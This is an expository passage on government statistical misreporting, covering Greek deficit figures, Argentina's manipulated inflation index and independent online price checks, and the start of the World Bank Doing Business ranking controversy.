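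The 3 per cent deficit limit continued to apply after a country joined the euro. A government that exceeds it enters the excessive deficit procedure, in which the finance ministers of the other member states can press it to cut spending or raise taxes and eventually impose penalties. Greek governments therefore had a reason to report a low deficit both before and after they joined.

### How the figure reached Eurostat

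Twice a year, each EU government sends its deficit and debt figures to Eurostat, the European Commission's statistical office. The Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) describes who produced Greece's figures. The General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, supplied the figures for central government, and another office in the ministry supplied those for EU grants. The National Statistical Service surveyed municipalities, pension funds and hospitals, and prepared the deficit figure jointly with the ministry. The Bank of Greece compiled the financial accounts, which record changes in what the government owns and owes.

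Other EU countries divided the work in similar ways, but in Greece officials sometimes passed on figures by telephone without a written record, and the statistical service was not independent of the finance ministry. The ministry was not officially a statistical authority, so the European rules for statisticians did not apply to it.

Eurostat checked Greece's figures by asking questions and visiting Athens, but compiled no Greek data itself. It published the figures, adding a reservation if it doubted them. The system relied on governments to cooperate in good faith, and the Commission admitted that "deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation."

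### The revisions of 2004

In March 2004 Eurostat published a reservation about the Greek figures. A new government took office the same month and ordered an audit of the public finances. By September, revisions had more than doubled the reported deficits.

| Deficit, % of GDP | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in March 2004 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reported in September 2004 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

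The revisions raised every figure from below the 3 per cent limit to above it. Military equipment accounted for most of the increase for 2000 to 2002. Governments were supposed to count the cost of a warship or tank when it was delivered. In 2002 Greek officials assured Eurostat that they had full information on deliveries, but in 2004 they admitted that this information was confidential. They had recorded only a small part of the spending.

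Greece had also left some interest out of its reported spending. From 1995 the government had agreed with large banks, most of which it owned, to postpone interest on some bonds and add it to the debt. Greek officials promised in 1997 and 1998 to count this interest as spending, but Eurostat learned only in 2004 that they had not. That November it published a report that found misreporting on 11 matters, in figures going back to 1997.

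### The revisions of 2009 and 2010

Greece held another election on 4 October 2009, and the government changed again. The deficit figure for 2009 later became notorious.

| Date of estimate | Deficit for 2009, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009, planned | 3.7 |
| October 2009, new government's forecast | 12.5 |
| April 2010, first result for the full year | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | 15.4 |

The largest jump, from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent, was between two forecasts. The European Commission attributed it to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions, but did not say how much each contributed. Eurostat checked only figures for past years, so it had not examined the 3.7 per cent forecast. The two later revisions concerned money the government had already spent or failed to collect.

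The figures for 2008 are better evidence of misreporting. Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0 per cent in April 2009, 5.6 per cent on 2 October and 7.7 per cent on 21 October, the day before Eurostat was due to publish. In the days before the 21 October report, the head of the statistical service repeatedly complained to Eurostat of political interference. He said that the General Accounting Office had first given him data implying 6.7 per cent, that he was then ordered to wait until the office had met the minister, and that he was finally ordered to send the new figures regardless of his objections.

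### Techniques that lowered the deficit

The detailed accounts are in an annex, the European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010).

#### Social security surpluses

The deficit covers the whole of government, so a surplus in the pension and health funds offsets a deficit in the ministries. If the ministries run a deficit of €10 billion and the funds have a surplus of €4 billion, the country reports a deficit of €6 billion. If the funds' true surplus is only €3 billion, the true deficit is €7 billion.

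Eurostat began asking about the Greek surplus in 1998 because it was much larger than those of other countries. Greece's statistical service estimated the surplus from an old survey and weak assumptions, and overstated it by €2.8 billion for 2001 to 2003.

Eurostat could test the surplus against the funds' assets. A fund that takes in a billion more than it spends should have a billion more in the bank or in investments, or a billion less debt. The reported surplus was repeatedly larger than the change in assets could explain. In April 2009 Eurostat made the statistical service subtract half of the unexplained difference from the surplus. By October the service had reduced the surplus by another €600 million, although its survey's coverage of the funds' revenue and spending had risen only from 90 to 92 per cent since April.

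#### Unpaid hospital bills

Under EU accounting rules, a government should count spending when it incurs the cost, even if it has not yet paid. Greek public hospitals bought medicines and equipment on credit and left suppliers waiting years for payment. In 2005 Greece admitted that it had never recorded about €1.3 billion of such bills for 2002 to 2004, and promised that this would not happen again.

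Eurostat staff who visited Athens in November 2009 found that the statistical service's own survey of hospitals showed much more unpaid debt than the service had reported.

| Added hospital debt, € million | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the survey | 563 | 629 | 937 | 1,153 |
| Reported to Eurostat | 563 | 575 | 603 | 535 |

The survey's figure doubled between 2005 and 2008, while the reported figure fell slightly. The statistical service replied that it thought the survey overestimated the debt. It said that a letter from the health ministry supported a total of about €2.2 billion, and that its national accounts division had not taken the decision. Eurostat had asked about hospital debts before it published the April 2009 figures, and the health ministry had certified the lower amount.

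#### Money for state companies

A government that buys shares in a profitable company exchanges cash for something of equal value, so the purchase does not add to its deficit. If the company will never earn a return, the payment is really a subsidy and should count as spending. In April 2009 Greece treated €50 million paid to two state companies, Themis and Tram, as share purchases. Greek officials said the companies were profitable when asked, but admitted in November that neither was.

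In the late 1990s Greece had used the same rule to lower its reported deficit with EU grants. When the EU sent money for a state-owned company through the government's accounts, officials counted it as revenue, then recorded the payment to the company as a purchase of shares. A grant of €100 million therefore lowered the reported deficit by €100 million, although the government had passed on all the money.

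A third method relied on DEKA, a state holding company for businesses awaiting privatisation. The state budget paid it €763 million in 2003 and €640 million in 2004. DEKA recorded the money as revenue, but the state budget did not record it as spending. DEKA counted as part of government, so the two entries should have cancelled out. Leaving out the spending made the deficit look smaller by the full amount of the payments until Eurostat noticed in 2006.

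#### Currency swaps

In a currency swap, a government with debt in dollars or yen agrees with a bank to exchange its future payments for payments in euros. Debt statistics then value the debt at the exchange rate in the contract. Suppose a government owes $10 billion when a euro buys $0.90, so its debt is €11.1 billion. If the bank agrees to use a rate of one dollar to the euro, the recorded debt falls to €10 billion. The bank has in effect lent the government €1.1 billion, to be repaid through higher payments later, but the debt figures leave out that loan.

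Greece made such a deal with the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2001. It reduced the reported debt and had much less effect on the deficit. Nick Dunbar described it in the trade magazine *Risk* in 2003, but it became a scandal only in February 2010.

The European Commission's January 2010 report dealt with a smaller matter, €210 million that Greece received for cancelling swaps in 2008 and counted as revenue, against the rules. It also described a September 2008 meeting at which Eurostat asked why Greece's adjustment for swaps was the largest in Europe relative to GDP. Greece's net liabilities on such contracts had reached €8.6 billion and were growing by more than €1 billion a year. Greek officials replied that the law forbade "fictitious derivative transactions." Eurostat asked them to look into the figures for 1998 to 2003, the period that included the Goldman Sachs deal.

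### Deliberate misreporting and disputed accounting

The European Commission gave a separate verdict on most of the corrections that raised the 2008 deficit between April and 21 October 2009.

| Correction | € million | Commission's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital debts | 2,600 | 2,500 of it wrongly added to 2008 on the finance ministry's instruction |
| Transfer to the electricity company's pension fund | 710 | Major doubts about the correction |
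| Tax revenue | 650 | Probably an error of method |
| Social security and local government | 600 | Greek explanation insufficient |
| Interest on the debt | 450 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Money from closed state accounts | 300 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Guaranteed debts of companies | 218 | Unwillingness to apply the rules |
| Cancelled swaps | 210 | Deliberate misreporting |

The three corrections for misreporting that the Commission classed as deliberate come to €960 million, or 0.4 per cent of GDP, out of a total revision of 2.6 per cent. The Commission also called the underreporting of hospital debts deliberate, and this adds about €620 million for 2008. Without the deliberate misreporting, Greece would still have reported a deficit of between 5 and 6 per cent for that year, well over the limit.

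The evidence of intent is strongest for interest and swaps. In March 2009 the debt office inside the General Accounting Office calculated an interest adjustment of €495 million, but its superiors sent the statistical service €45 million. They also sent a table in which someone had entered the correction for swaps and then cancelled it with an equal and opposite amount. The General Accounting Office told Eurostat that it had sent the right figures and could not know how the wrong ones had got into the tables, but the statistical service then produced the emails it had been sent.

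The statistical service had also altered the figure for EU grants. The change, reported on 2 October, two days before the election, lowered the 2008 deficit by nearly €200 million. The service told Eurostat that it had new information, but the office that handled the grants said its data had not changed since April.

The €2.5 billion of hospital debt is overstated, at least for 2008. The new government ordered the statistical service, over its objections, to record the whole sum in that year, although the bills came from several years and nobody knew the true total. This let the new ministers blame their predecessors for the old costs, as Liaoning's new leaders could when they corrected that province's GDP.

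### Why the warnings did not stop it

Eurostat attached reservations to the Greek figures five times between 2005 and 2009. It visited Greece about ten times, and Greece was the only country to receive its more intensive methodological visits. A visit in 2008 led Greece to raise its reported deficit for 2007 from 2.8 per cent, just under the limit, to 3.5 per cent.

A reservation did Greece little harm, however, and each one concerned a specific technical problem that officials could promise to fix. The Commission also began legal proceedings against Greece in 2004, but closed them in 2007 because Greece had dealt with the specific complaints, although the Commission knew deeper problems remained.

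In 2005 the Commission asked member states for regular inspections and a general right to the information it needed. The governments, which could themselves face such inspections, granted much less. Eurostat could make methodological visits only where it saw substantial risks, had to stay within the "purely statistical domain", and was to deal with the officials responsible for the deficit reports.

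A Greek citizen complained to the European Ombudsman that Eurostat should have audited the figures, arguing that its power to amend a country's data must include the power to audit them. In June 2011 the Ombudsman found no maladministration. He accepted as plausible Eurostat's case that it had no audit powers at the time and had diligently used the powers it did have. His decision relied heavily on the Commission's own report, and the Commission had an interest in showing that its staff had done what they could. In the report, the Commission does concede one mistake, Eurostat's acceptance of the 5.0 per cent figure in April 2009.

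Investors provided little independent check on Greece's reported deficits, even though they would lose money if Greece failed to repay its debts. For most of the years from 2002 to 2007, Greece paid only about a quarter of a percentage point more than Germany to borrow for ten years, and the revelations of 2004 hardly changed that. The European Central Bank accepted bonds from both countries as security for its loans, and many investors assumed that other euro countries would rescue Greece despite a treaty clause against bailouts. The interest rate was a very poor proxy for the state of Greek finances because it reflected the likelihood of repayment, including the chance of a rescue.

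### Testing the digits

Economists have also looked for signs of manipulation in the digits of the reported figures. In many sets of numbers, especially those that span several orders of magnitude, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d*:

share(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of numbers have a first digit of 1, 18 per cent have a 2 and less than 5 per cent have a 9. Growth is one reason for this pattern. An amount that grows by 5 per cent a year takes about 14 years to go from 100 to 200, but only about two to go from 900 to 1,000, so it spends far longer with a first digit of 1. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly.

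Bernhard Rauch and three co-authors applied the law to data that EU governments had reported to Eurostat for 1999 to 2009, in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011). They measured each country's distance from the expected shares with a standard statistic:

χ² = *n* × the sum over all nine digits of (observed share − expected share)² / expected share

Here *n* is the number of figures tested. Greece deviated most among the euro countries.

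The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study appeared after Greece's revisions, when Greece was already expected to stand out. Some country also has to come top of any such ranking. At the usual threshold, about 5 per cent of honest sets of figures fail the test by chance, so one or two of the 27 countries would fail even if all were honest. Honest data can also depart from the law for other reasons, such as when all the amounts fall within a narrow range.

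The test is also badly suited to some of the Greek misreporting. When officials replaced €495 million with €45 million, the first digit remained 4. Military deliveries that nobody recorded have no digits to examine. The test takes little work and needs no cooperation from the government, so an auditor could use it to decide where to look first, but someone would still have to examine the accounts.

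### What worked

Both large corrections followed an election that the opposition won. A new government could correct its predecessor's figures with little political risk, and it controlled the ministry that held the records. But a country cannot rely on elections to correct its statistics, and the hospital debts show that a new government may overstate its predecessor's deficits.

Access to the underlying records was more reliable. In November 2009 Eurostat questioned the statistical service and the General Accounting Office, then asked each for a written report. Their answers contradicted each other, which led to the emails about interest and swaps. In 2010 the EU adopted Regulation 679/2010, which lets Eurostat examine the accounts of government bodies and makes officials accountable for the data they report. The European Ombudsman noted that people had called these "audit-like powers",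 though Eurostat maintained they did not make it an auditor.

Greece passed a law in 2010 that made its statistical office independent and renamed it ELSTAT. Eurostat accepted the country's figures without reservations from 2011 to 2015, as Andersen notes, though the International Monetary Fund later warned that political interference might return.

Since late 2011 the EU has also been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2 per cent of its GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence. For an economy the size of Greece's in 2008, the maximum would be about €480 million. In July 2015 EU ministers imposed the first such fine, €18.93 million, on Spain, because the region of Valencia had failed to report health spending for years. The case closely resembled that of the Greek hospital debts, but the finding was serious negligence rather than intent. Spain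 challenged the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2017. Austria was fined €26.8 million in 2018 over debts that the state of Salzburg had not properly reported.

Both fines were far below the maximum. Spain's was less than 1 per cent of it, so the investigation and publicity probably deter misreporting more than the money does. Because national governments pay the fines, they also have a reason to check what their regions report.

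### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had worked at the International Monetary Fund for two decades, became head of the statistical office in August 2010. In November he reported a deficit of 15.4 per cent for 2009, and Eurostat accepted it. Greek prosecutors charged him in 2013.

His critics, among them Zoe Georganta, a member of ELSTAT's board, argued that he had inflated the deficit to justify the spending cuts that foreign lenders demanded. They objected in particular to his counting several loss-making state companies as part of the government, which added their losses and debts to its own. They also complained that he had sent the figures to Eurostat without a board vote.

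The timing is evidence against the main accusation. Greece had already reported a deficit of 13.6 per cent, and had agreed its first rescue loan in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office. His revision added 1.8 percentage points. The critics' suspicion was not absurd, since the finance ministry had overstated the 2008 deficit only a year earlier. But that happened before his tenure, and Eurostat objected to it.

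Judges repeatedly dismissed the charge that Georgiou had inflated the deficit, most recently in 2019. The courts treated the missing board vote as a separate offence and acquitted him of it in 2016, but after a retrial in 2017 he received a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty, which Greece's Supreme Court upheld in 2018. The conviction concerned the procedure and did not find that his figures were wrong. Georgiou argued that European rules make the head of a statistical office solely responsible for its figures, and that putting a deficit to a vote would invite the interference the rules were meant to prevent.

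In a separate civil case, a former head of the national accounts division sued him over a statement he had made defending the revised figures. The court found him liable for "simple slander", an offence in Greek law that can include true statements if they damage someone's reputation.

In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the breach-of-duty proceedings against Andreas Georgiou had been unfair, because the Greek Supreme Court had not explained why it refused to ask the EU's Court of Justice about the European rules. In September 2026 the Supreme Court annulled his conviction, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). The Greek site bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) reported the ruling on the same day in nearly identical words, so it may not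 be independent confirmation. The annulled conviction is presumably the one for breach of duty, which had stood for nine years.

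## Argentina's inflation rate and the online price index

Outsiders can check an inflation rate more easily than a government deficit, because anyone can see shop prices. From 2007 to 2015 the Argentine government published inflation rates averaging about ten percentage points below other estimates. Economists inside and outside the country built their own price indexes in response, and the government tried to stop some of them from publishing.

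### The takeover of the statistics institute

Inflation in Argentina reached 12.3 per cent in 2005. The following year the government imposed price controls, organised boycotts of retailers and pressed the National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC) to change its methods. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that the government asked INDEC to reveal which shops it surveyed, give less weight to items whose prices were rising fastest, and record controlled prices even for goods the shops did not have in stock.

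In January 2007 an assistant to Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic commerce, arrived at INDEC. The government suspended Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index (CPI), then dismissed her in February and gave the assistant her job. Monthly inflation fell from 1.1 per cent in January to 0.4 per cent in February. INDEC stopped publishing several of the detailed series behind the index and announced changes of method that it never explained.

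The official CPI covered only Greater Buenos Aires, so provincial figures could contradict it. In September 2007 INDEC altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publishing it, and in May 2008 it dropped a national index that used prices from seven provinces. Employees who spoke publicly about the intervention kept protesting every month.

### What a low figure was worth

Part of Argentina's public debt was linked to inflation, so the government owed less when the CPI rose more slowly. After three years of 20 per cent annual inflation, it would owe 173 pesos, before interest, on a 100-peso bond of this kind. If INDEC reported 8 per cent a year instead, it would owe only 126 pesos, more than a quarter less.

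The actual gain was smaller, because the government's own pension funds held most of the linked bonds. Investors also noticed the manipulation. The bonds quickly lost value, and the government had to pay much higher interest on new debt, including 15 per cent on bonds it sold to Venezuela in 2008.

Alberto Cavallo, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), mentions another possible motive. A budget that assumes low inflation also predicts low tax revenue, and the national government could avoid sharing any revenue above the forecast with the provinces. But he thinks both gains were negligible compared with the damage to the economy. In his view, the government probably wanted to hide a rise in prices that it believed was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit the truth.

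The low CPI figures created a problem in the national accounts. If the GDP deflator had risen as slowly as the CPI, real growth would have appeared to exceed 10 per cent for several years. INDEC let the deflator rise faster than the CPI, which did the government little harm because few journalists or voters follow the deflator. According to INDEC's own figures, by late 2012 the CPI was rising by about 10 per cent a year, the deflator by about 20 per cent and wages by about 30 per cent.

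### Building an index from supermarket websites

*Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) uses prices that software collected every day from supermarket websites between October 2007 and March 2011. The data cover two retailers in Argentina and one each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, averaging about 20,750 products per retailer. A web page's code places each price between tags that rarely change, so the software could find the price and store it with the product's identity and category.

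He turned the prices into an index in four steps.

1. For each product, he divided the day's price by the previous day's.
2. Within each category, such as milk, he took the geometric mean of these ratios. For *n* products, this means multiplying the ratios together and taking the *n*th root.
3. He multiplied the daily means together to get an index for the category.
4. He averaged the category indexes using the weights from the country's official CPI.

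If the price of one brand of milk rises by 10 per cent and the price of another does not change, the category rises by 4.9 per cent, since √(1.10 × 1.00) = 1.049. If milk has a tenth of the weight in the index and nothing else changes, the whole index rises by about 0.5 per cent.

A product left the index when the shop stopped selling it, and a new one counted from its second day. Because Cavallo used official weights, different assumptions about what people buy could not explain any gap between his index and the official one. Supermarket goods made up about 49 per cent of Argentina's CPI, so he compared his index only with the official figures for food, drink and household products.

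### The test in four neighbouring countries

Before he used the index to judge Argentina, Cavallo checked that it matched official figures elsewhere.

| Average annual inflation | Online index | Official index, same kinds of goods |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

In Brazil and Colombia, the online and official averages were also nearly identical. In the proxy model, the multiplier *b* is close to 1 because the index measures prices directly. An analyst therefore does not need to estimate an elasticity, as they would with night lights or electricity.

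The match was worse from month to month, since a single shop may change its prices earlier or later than others. It was best in Chile, where the supermarket had 27 per cent of the market and the capital made up 55 per cent of the national CPI. The Brazilian chain had 15 per cent of its market, and Rio de Janeiro made up only 17.3 per cent of the CPI. Cavallo could not sort the Venezuelan data into official categories, so he had to leave out the weights.

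### The results for Argentina

Between October 2007 and March 2011, the online index for Argentina more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35 per cent. Yet their monthly inflation rates were closely correlated, more so than in any of the other countries. That would be surprising if the indexes differed only because the supermarket was unrepresentative.

Cavallo found that he could approximate the official index by taking one third of each day's online inflation. He inferred that somebody was probably leaving the individual prices alone and changing the totals at the end of the process, a stage only a handful of people see. The exact fraction is uncertain. If the online index exactly doubled, a third of its daily inflation would compound to a rise of about 26 per cent, so the official rise of 35 per cent implies a fraction nearer two-fifths.

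He also tested other explanations for the gap:

- A second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, also showed much higher inflation than the official figures.
- So did an index of the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. Shops raised those prices quickly once each control ended.
- For a basket of 45 basic foods, matched to the one INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, online prices rose by 91 per cent and the official cost by 31 per cent. During a farmers' strike in March 2008, online food prices jumped but the official cost of the basket hardly reacted.

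Online prices might also have risen faster than prices in shops. Cavallo compared the two for a small sample from the main supermarket and found similar inflation in January 2009. If the supermarket's shelf prices had followed the official index throughout, its online customers would have been paying about 50% more than people in the store by March 2011.

False inflation figures also distorted the poverty rate. Using food prices from the online index raises the share of people in extreme poverty in early 2011 from 2.5 to 6.69 per cent, and the share in poverty from 9.9 to 25.9 per cent. When Cavallo replaced the GDP deflator with the online index, estimated annual growth in March 2011 fell from the official 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The 0.5 per cent figure is rough because supermarket prices are a poor guide to the cost of machinery or government services.

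### How good a check was it?

The online index does well on the first of the four conditions for a useful check, since it moved with official prices in four other countries. It only partly meets the second, because the government could control the prices themselves, even though it could not alter data collected by a computer abroad. In February 2013 the government froze the prices of hundreds of products in large supermarket chains, which made supermarkets a less reliable guide to the rest of the economy.

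On the third condition, no official gained anything from a high or low online figure. PriceStats, a private American company connected with Cavallo's research project, later produced the index commercially, but it benefited from being believed and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

The fourth condition, a stable relation to the truth, was the hardest to test. Cavallo's data began nine months after the takeover, so he could not compare them with unmanipulated Argentine figures and had to rely on comparisons in other countries. Another unofficial index fills this gap because it combined the CPIs of nine provinces, weighted to follow the official index as closely as possible before the manipulation. Once the manipulation began, it diverged from the official CPI by about as much as the online index did. So did an index by Bevacqua, who had moved to a think tank and still used INDEC's old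 method.

### Fines, threats and the Congress average

The Argentine government also pursued private economists. In February 2011 Moreno asked consultancies for the methods behind their inflation estimates, and most refused. In March the government fined some of them 500,000 pesos each. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the consultancies received letters threatening criminal prosecution if they kept publishing.

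According to Cavallo, most independent economists were forced to stop publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress had immunity from prosecution, so from May 2011 they collected the private estimates and published a monthly average. This protected the economists who produced the estimates, though an average of unnamed sources is harder to examine than a single index with a published method. The national government also pressured the provinces, which depend on it for tax revenue, and seven announced they would stop publishing inflation figures.

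### The Economist and the International Monetary Fund

In February 2012 *The Economist* stopped publishing Argentina's official inflation rate and replaced it with the PriceStats index. The IMF, whose members must give it accurate data, moved more slowly. On 1 February it regretted "the absence of progress" in bringing Argentina's CPI into line with international guidelines (IMF 2012).

Exactly a year later, the IMF (2013) censured Argentina for inaccurate CPI and GDP data. The Bangkok Post called the step unprecedented and said Argentina could eventually lose its votes in the Fund or even its membership. The economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, complained of a "double standard". MercoPress (2013) reported that President Cristina Fernández denied any wrongdoing. The Fund gave her government until 29 September to correct the figures.

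Argentina missed the deadline, but in January 2014 INDEC introduced a new index. The official monthly inflation rate roughly matched the unofficial estimates at first, then fell below them again within a few months. In April the government announced that it would no longer publish the official poverty index.

The manipulation ended after the opposition candidate, Mauricio Macri, became president in December 2015. The new head of INDEC, Jorge Todesca, compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the CPI while his staff rebuilt it. Bevacqua returned as technical director but lost her job again in February 2016. The IMF (2016) lifted the censure on 9 November, nearly ten years after the government took over INDEC.

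### What people believed when they distrusted the figure

A university in Buenos Aires had been asking households since August 2006 how much inflation they expected. Soon after the takeover, households' answers moved away from the official rate and towards the unofficial ones. But the surveys could not show whether people ignored the official figure or corrected for its bias.

Cavallo and his two colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a model in which people learn from two sources:

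new belief = (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂) × old belief + *w*₁ × unofficial figure + *w*₂ × (official figure − expected bias)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ depend on how precise people think each source is. Someone who expects the official rate to be ten points too low will treat an official 10 per cent much like an unofficial 20 per cent.

In December 2012 the economists tested this in an online opinion survey of 3,138 people. One group received no information. Each of six other groups read one sentence that gave the past year's inflation as 10, 20 or 30 per cent, according to either an official or an unofficial indicator. All the figures came from existing indicators. The three official rates were INDEC's figures for consumer prices, the GDP deflator and wages, and the unofficial 10 per cent came from a think tank close to the government. The economists then asked people what they thought inflation had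 been.

| Figure in the message | Average belief, official source | Average belief, unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People who read no message estimated inflation at 28.3 per cent on average. People who read an official rate of 10 per cent gave almost the same estimate as people who read an unofficial rate of 20 per cent, and an official 20 had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 30. So people used the official figure but added roughly ten points to it. Publishing the official CPI rate of 10 per cent barely changed the average belief, so it gained the government very little.

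Some of the reaction was probably not real learning, since people tend to shift their answers towards any number they have just read. In the economists' earlier experiments, only about half of the reaction was real learning. That tendency cannot explain why the same number had a different effect when it came from a different source. The sample is a greater limitation. About 61 per cent of the respondents had completed college or similar training, compared with 16 per cent of the population, and only 24 per cent had voted for Fernández, who won 54 per cent of the vote in 2011. The economists found a similar result when they reweighted the sample to match the population.

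People also reacted more strongly to bad news. Increasing the unofficial figure from 10 to 20 per cent raised the average belief about inflation by 2.5 points, while increasing it from 20 to 30 raised it by 5.9. Outside the experiment, unofficial inflation fell by five points between December 2012 and July 2013, partly because of the price freeze, but expected inflation rose by one point. The economists suggest that years of manipulation had taught people to distrust any low figure, even from a private source, but they had no experiment from before 2007 to test this. If they are right, the manipulation made it harder to convince people when inflation really did fall.

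### The dispute over the new basket

According to INDEC, consumer prices rose by 2.2 per cent in October 2026 and were 33.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. ABC Color's *Precios al consumidor en Argentina se desaceleran al 33,1 % interanual* (2026) gives inflation as 117.8 per cent in 2024 and 31.5 per cent in 2025. President Javier Milei's government had assumed 10.1 per cent inflation for 2026 in its budget, but prices rose by more than that in the first four months.

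The current dispute is about the weights in the index, which INDEC still bases on a household spending survey from 2004–05. INDEC had announced that it would switch in January 2026 to a survey from 2017–18, in which people spend more on services. Infobae's *Cuál fue el pedido del FMI sobre la medición del IPC* (2026) reports that the IMF had expected the change by the end of 2025. Joaquín Cottani, a former deputy economy minister, says the new index was ready in 2024.

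INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February 2026, eight days before the new index was due to be released for the first time. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the index until inflation had firmly come down and appointed INDEC's technical director, Pedro Lines, to replace Lavagna. Caputo argued that if the index changed now, critics would later attribute the fall in inflation to the new method. El Litoral's *Caputo confirmó al nuevo titular del INDEC* quotes him as saying that the new index gave practically the same result, or a slightly lower one.

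His argument makes sense only if the new index would show lower inflation, and most of the evidence suggests it would show higher inflation. The central bank had said shortly before that the new weights would have shown higher inflation. MDZ's *El Gobierno decidió postergar la nueva medición de la inflación* collected estimates from private economists, who put 2025 inflation at 32.2 per cent with the new weights, only 0.7 percentage points above the official rate. For 2024, when the government cut energy subsidies, their estimates range from 123.5 to 134.8 per cent, compared with the official 117.8.

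The range is wide because the result depends on when the new weights take effect. Housing, water, electricity and other fuels have a weight of 14.5 per cent in the newer survey and 9.4 per cent in the old one. If their prices stayed frozen for years while all other prices tripled, their share of the index would shrink from 14.5 to about 5 per cent. A later jump in electricity bills would then add much less to inflation than if the new weights had taken effect just before it.

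In its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026), the American Statistical Association accused the government of interfering with official statistics "once again". The government denied it, and Caputo said there was nothing to hide. The post also described the CPI as delayed, which is too strong, because INDEC kept publishing the old index every month. Nobody has produced evidence that INDEC staff changed any prices. The case is closer to withholding data than to falsifying it, and the gap for 2025 is tiny compared with the ten-point gap of the Fernández years.

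The gap may have grown in 2026. El Litoral's *Tras tocar un piso en agosto, los precios volvieron a acelerarse* (2026) reports that regulated prices, which include gas and vehicle fuel, rose by 35.2 per cent in the first ten months, while core prices, which exclude regulated and seasonal items, rose by 23.6 per cent. The newer survey gives more weight to household energy and transport, so using it would probably have given a higher total. In November economists were still debating the difference on Perfil's discussion programme *RDEco* (2026), and INDEC was still using the weights from 2004–05.

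## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank, a lender owned by its member governments, compiled the Doing Business ranking itself. A government that wanted a higher place could complain to the bank's managers, who in 2017 were asking member governments for money. It could not order its own statisticians to improve the result, as Argentina's government did with inflation figures.

### How the bank built the ranking

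The World Bank first published Doing Business in 2003, covering five topics and 133 economies. The 2020 edition ranked 190 economies on ten topics about a company's dealings with the state, such as registering, getting a building permit, paying taxes and enforcing a contract.

For each topic, staff described a standard firm or transaction and sent questionnaires to local experts such as lawyers, accountants and freight forwarders. The experts stated what the law required and how many steps, how much time and how much money it took. According to the World Bank's account of the method, about 15,000 people contributed to the 2020 edition, and there were more than seven answers on average for each topic and country. Staff covered one city in each country, except in 11 large countries, including China and India, where they covered two and weighted them by population.

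Staff then turned each measurement into a score from 0, for a benchmark of the world's worst practice, to 100, for the best:

score = 100 × (worst − value) / (worst − best)

If the worst benchmark for a permit is 200 days and the best is zero, a country where a permit takes 50 days scores 75. The bank averaged the scores into topics, averaged the ten topics, and ranked the countries by the result.

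Some topics depended more on legal judgement than on counting days. The getting credit topic used two checklists totalling 20 points. One extra checklist point raised a country's topic score by 5 points and its overall score by half a point, which could move it up several places in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close.

### Governments that aimed at the rank

In May 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place in the ranking to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. India and Morocco aimed for the top 50, and Indonesia for 40th. The World Bank's own evaluators describe these targets in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. They also found that the bank often wrote memos for governments on which laws and procedures to change to raise their scores.

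India climbed from 130th place in 2016 to 77th in 2018. Part of the rise came from real changes to procedures. According to Brookings, an American think tank, by the edition published in October 2018 a construction permit took 18 procedures and 95 days, and India had reached 52nd place for construction permits. But India's ranking covered only Delhi and Mumbai. The Centre for Civil Society's *Delhi’s Reforms To Improve Ease Of Doing Business Largely Window-Dressing* (2018) found that the reforms in Delhi had not benefited small entrepreneurs.

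Changes in method also helped India's ranking. When the bank revised the credit topic in 2014, it published India's score for that year under both methods, 81.25 under the old one and 65 under the new. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, joined the two series by multiplying India's later credit scores by 1.25 (81.25/65). After such adjustments, India's rise in the ranking looked much smaller.

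The indicators matched firms' experience poorly, as one would expect from Goodhart's law. The evaluators compared them with the bank's surveys of firms and found a correlation of 0.23 for the time needed to get a construction permit and 0.10 for the time needed to get an electricity connection. Governments chasing the rank don't explain all of the mismatch, because the indicators came from questionnaires about a standard case, while the surveys covered real ones. In one country that had thoroughly streamlined its permits, firms said they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe.

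### The dispute over Chile

In 2013 an outside panel advised the bank to drop the overall ranking, but the bank refused, as Devex, a news service on development aid, reported in 2020. Chile then fell from 34th in 2014 to 57th in 2017, while the socialist Michelle Bachelet was president (yearly ranks from Business Recorder). In January 2018 Paul Romer, the bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile in the *Wall Street Journal* and said that changes in method had given the wrong impression of the country's business climate.

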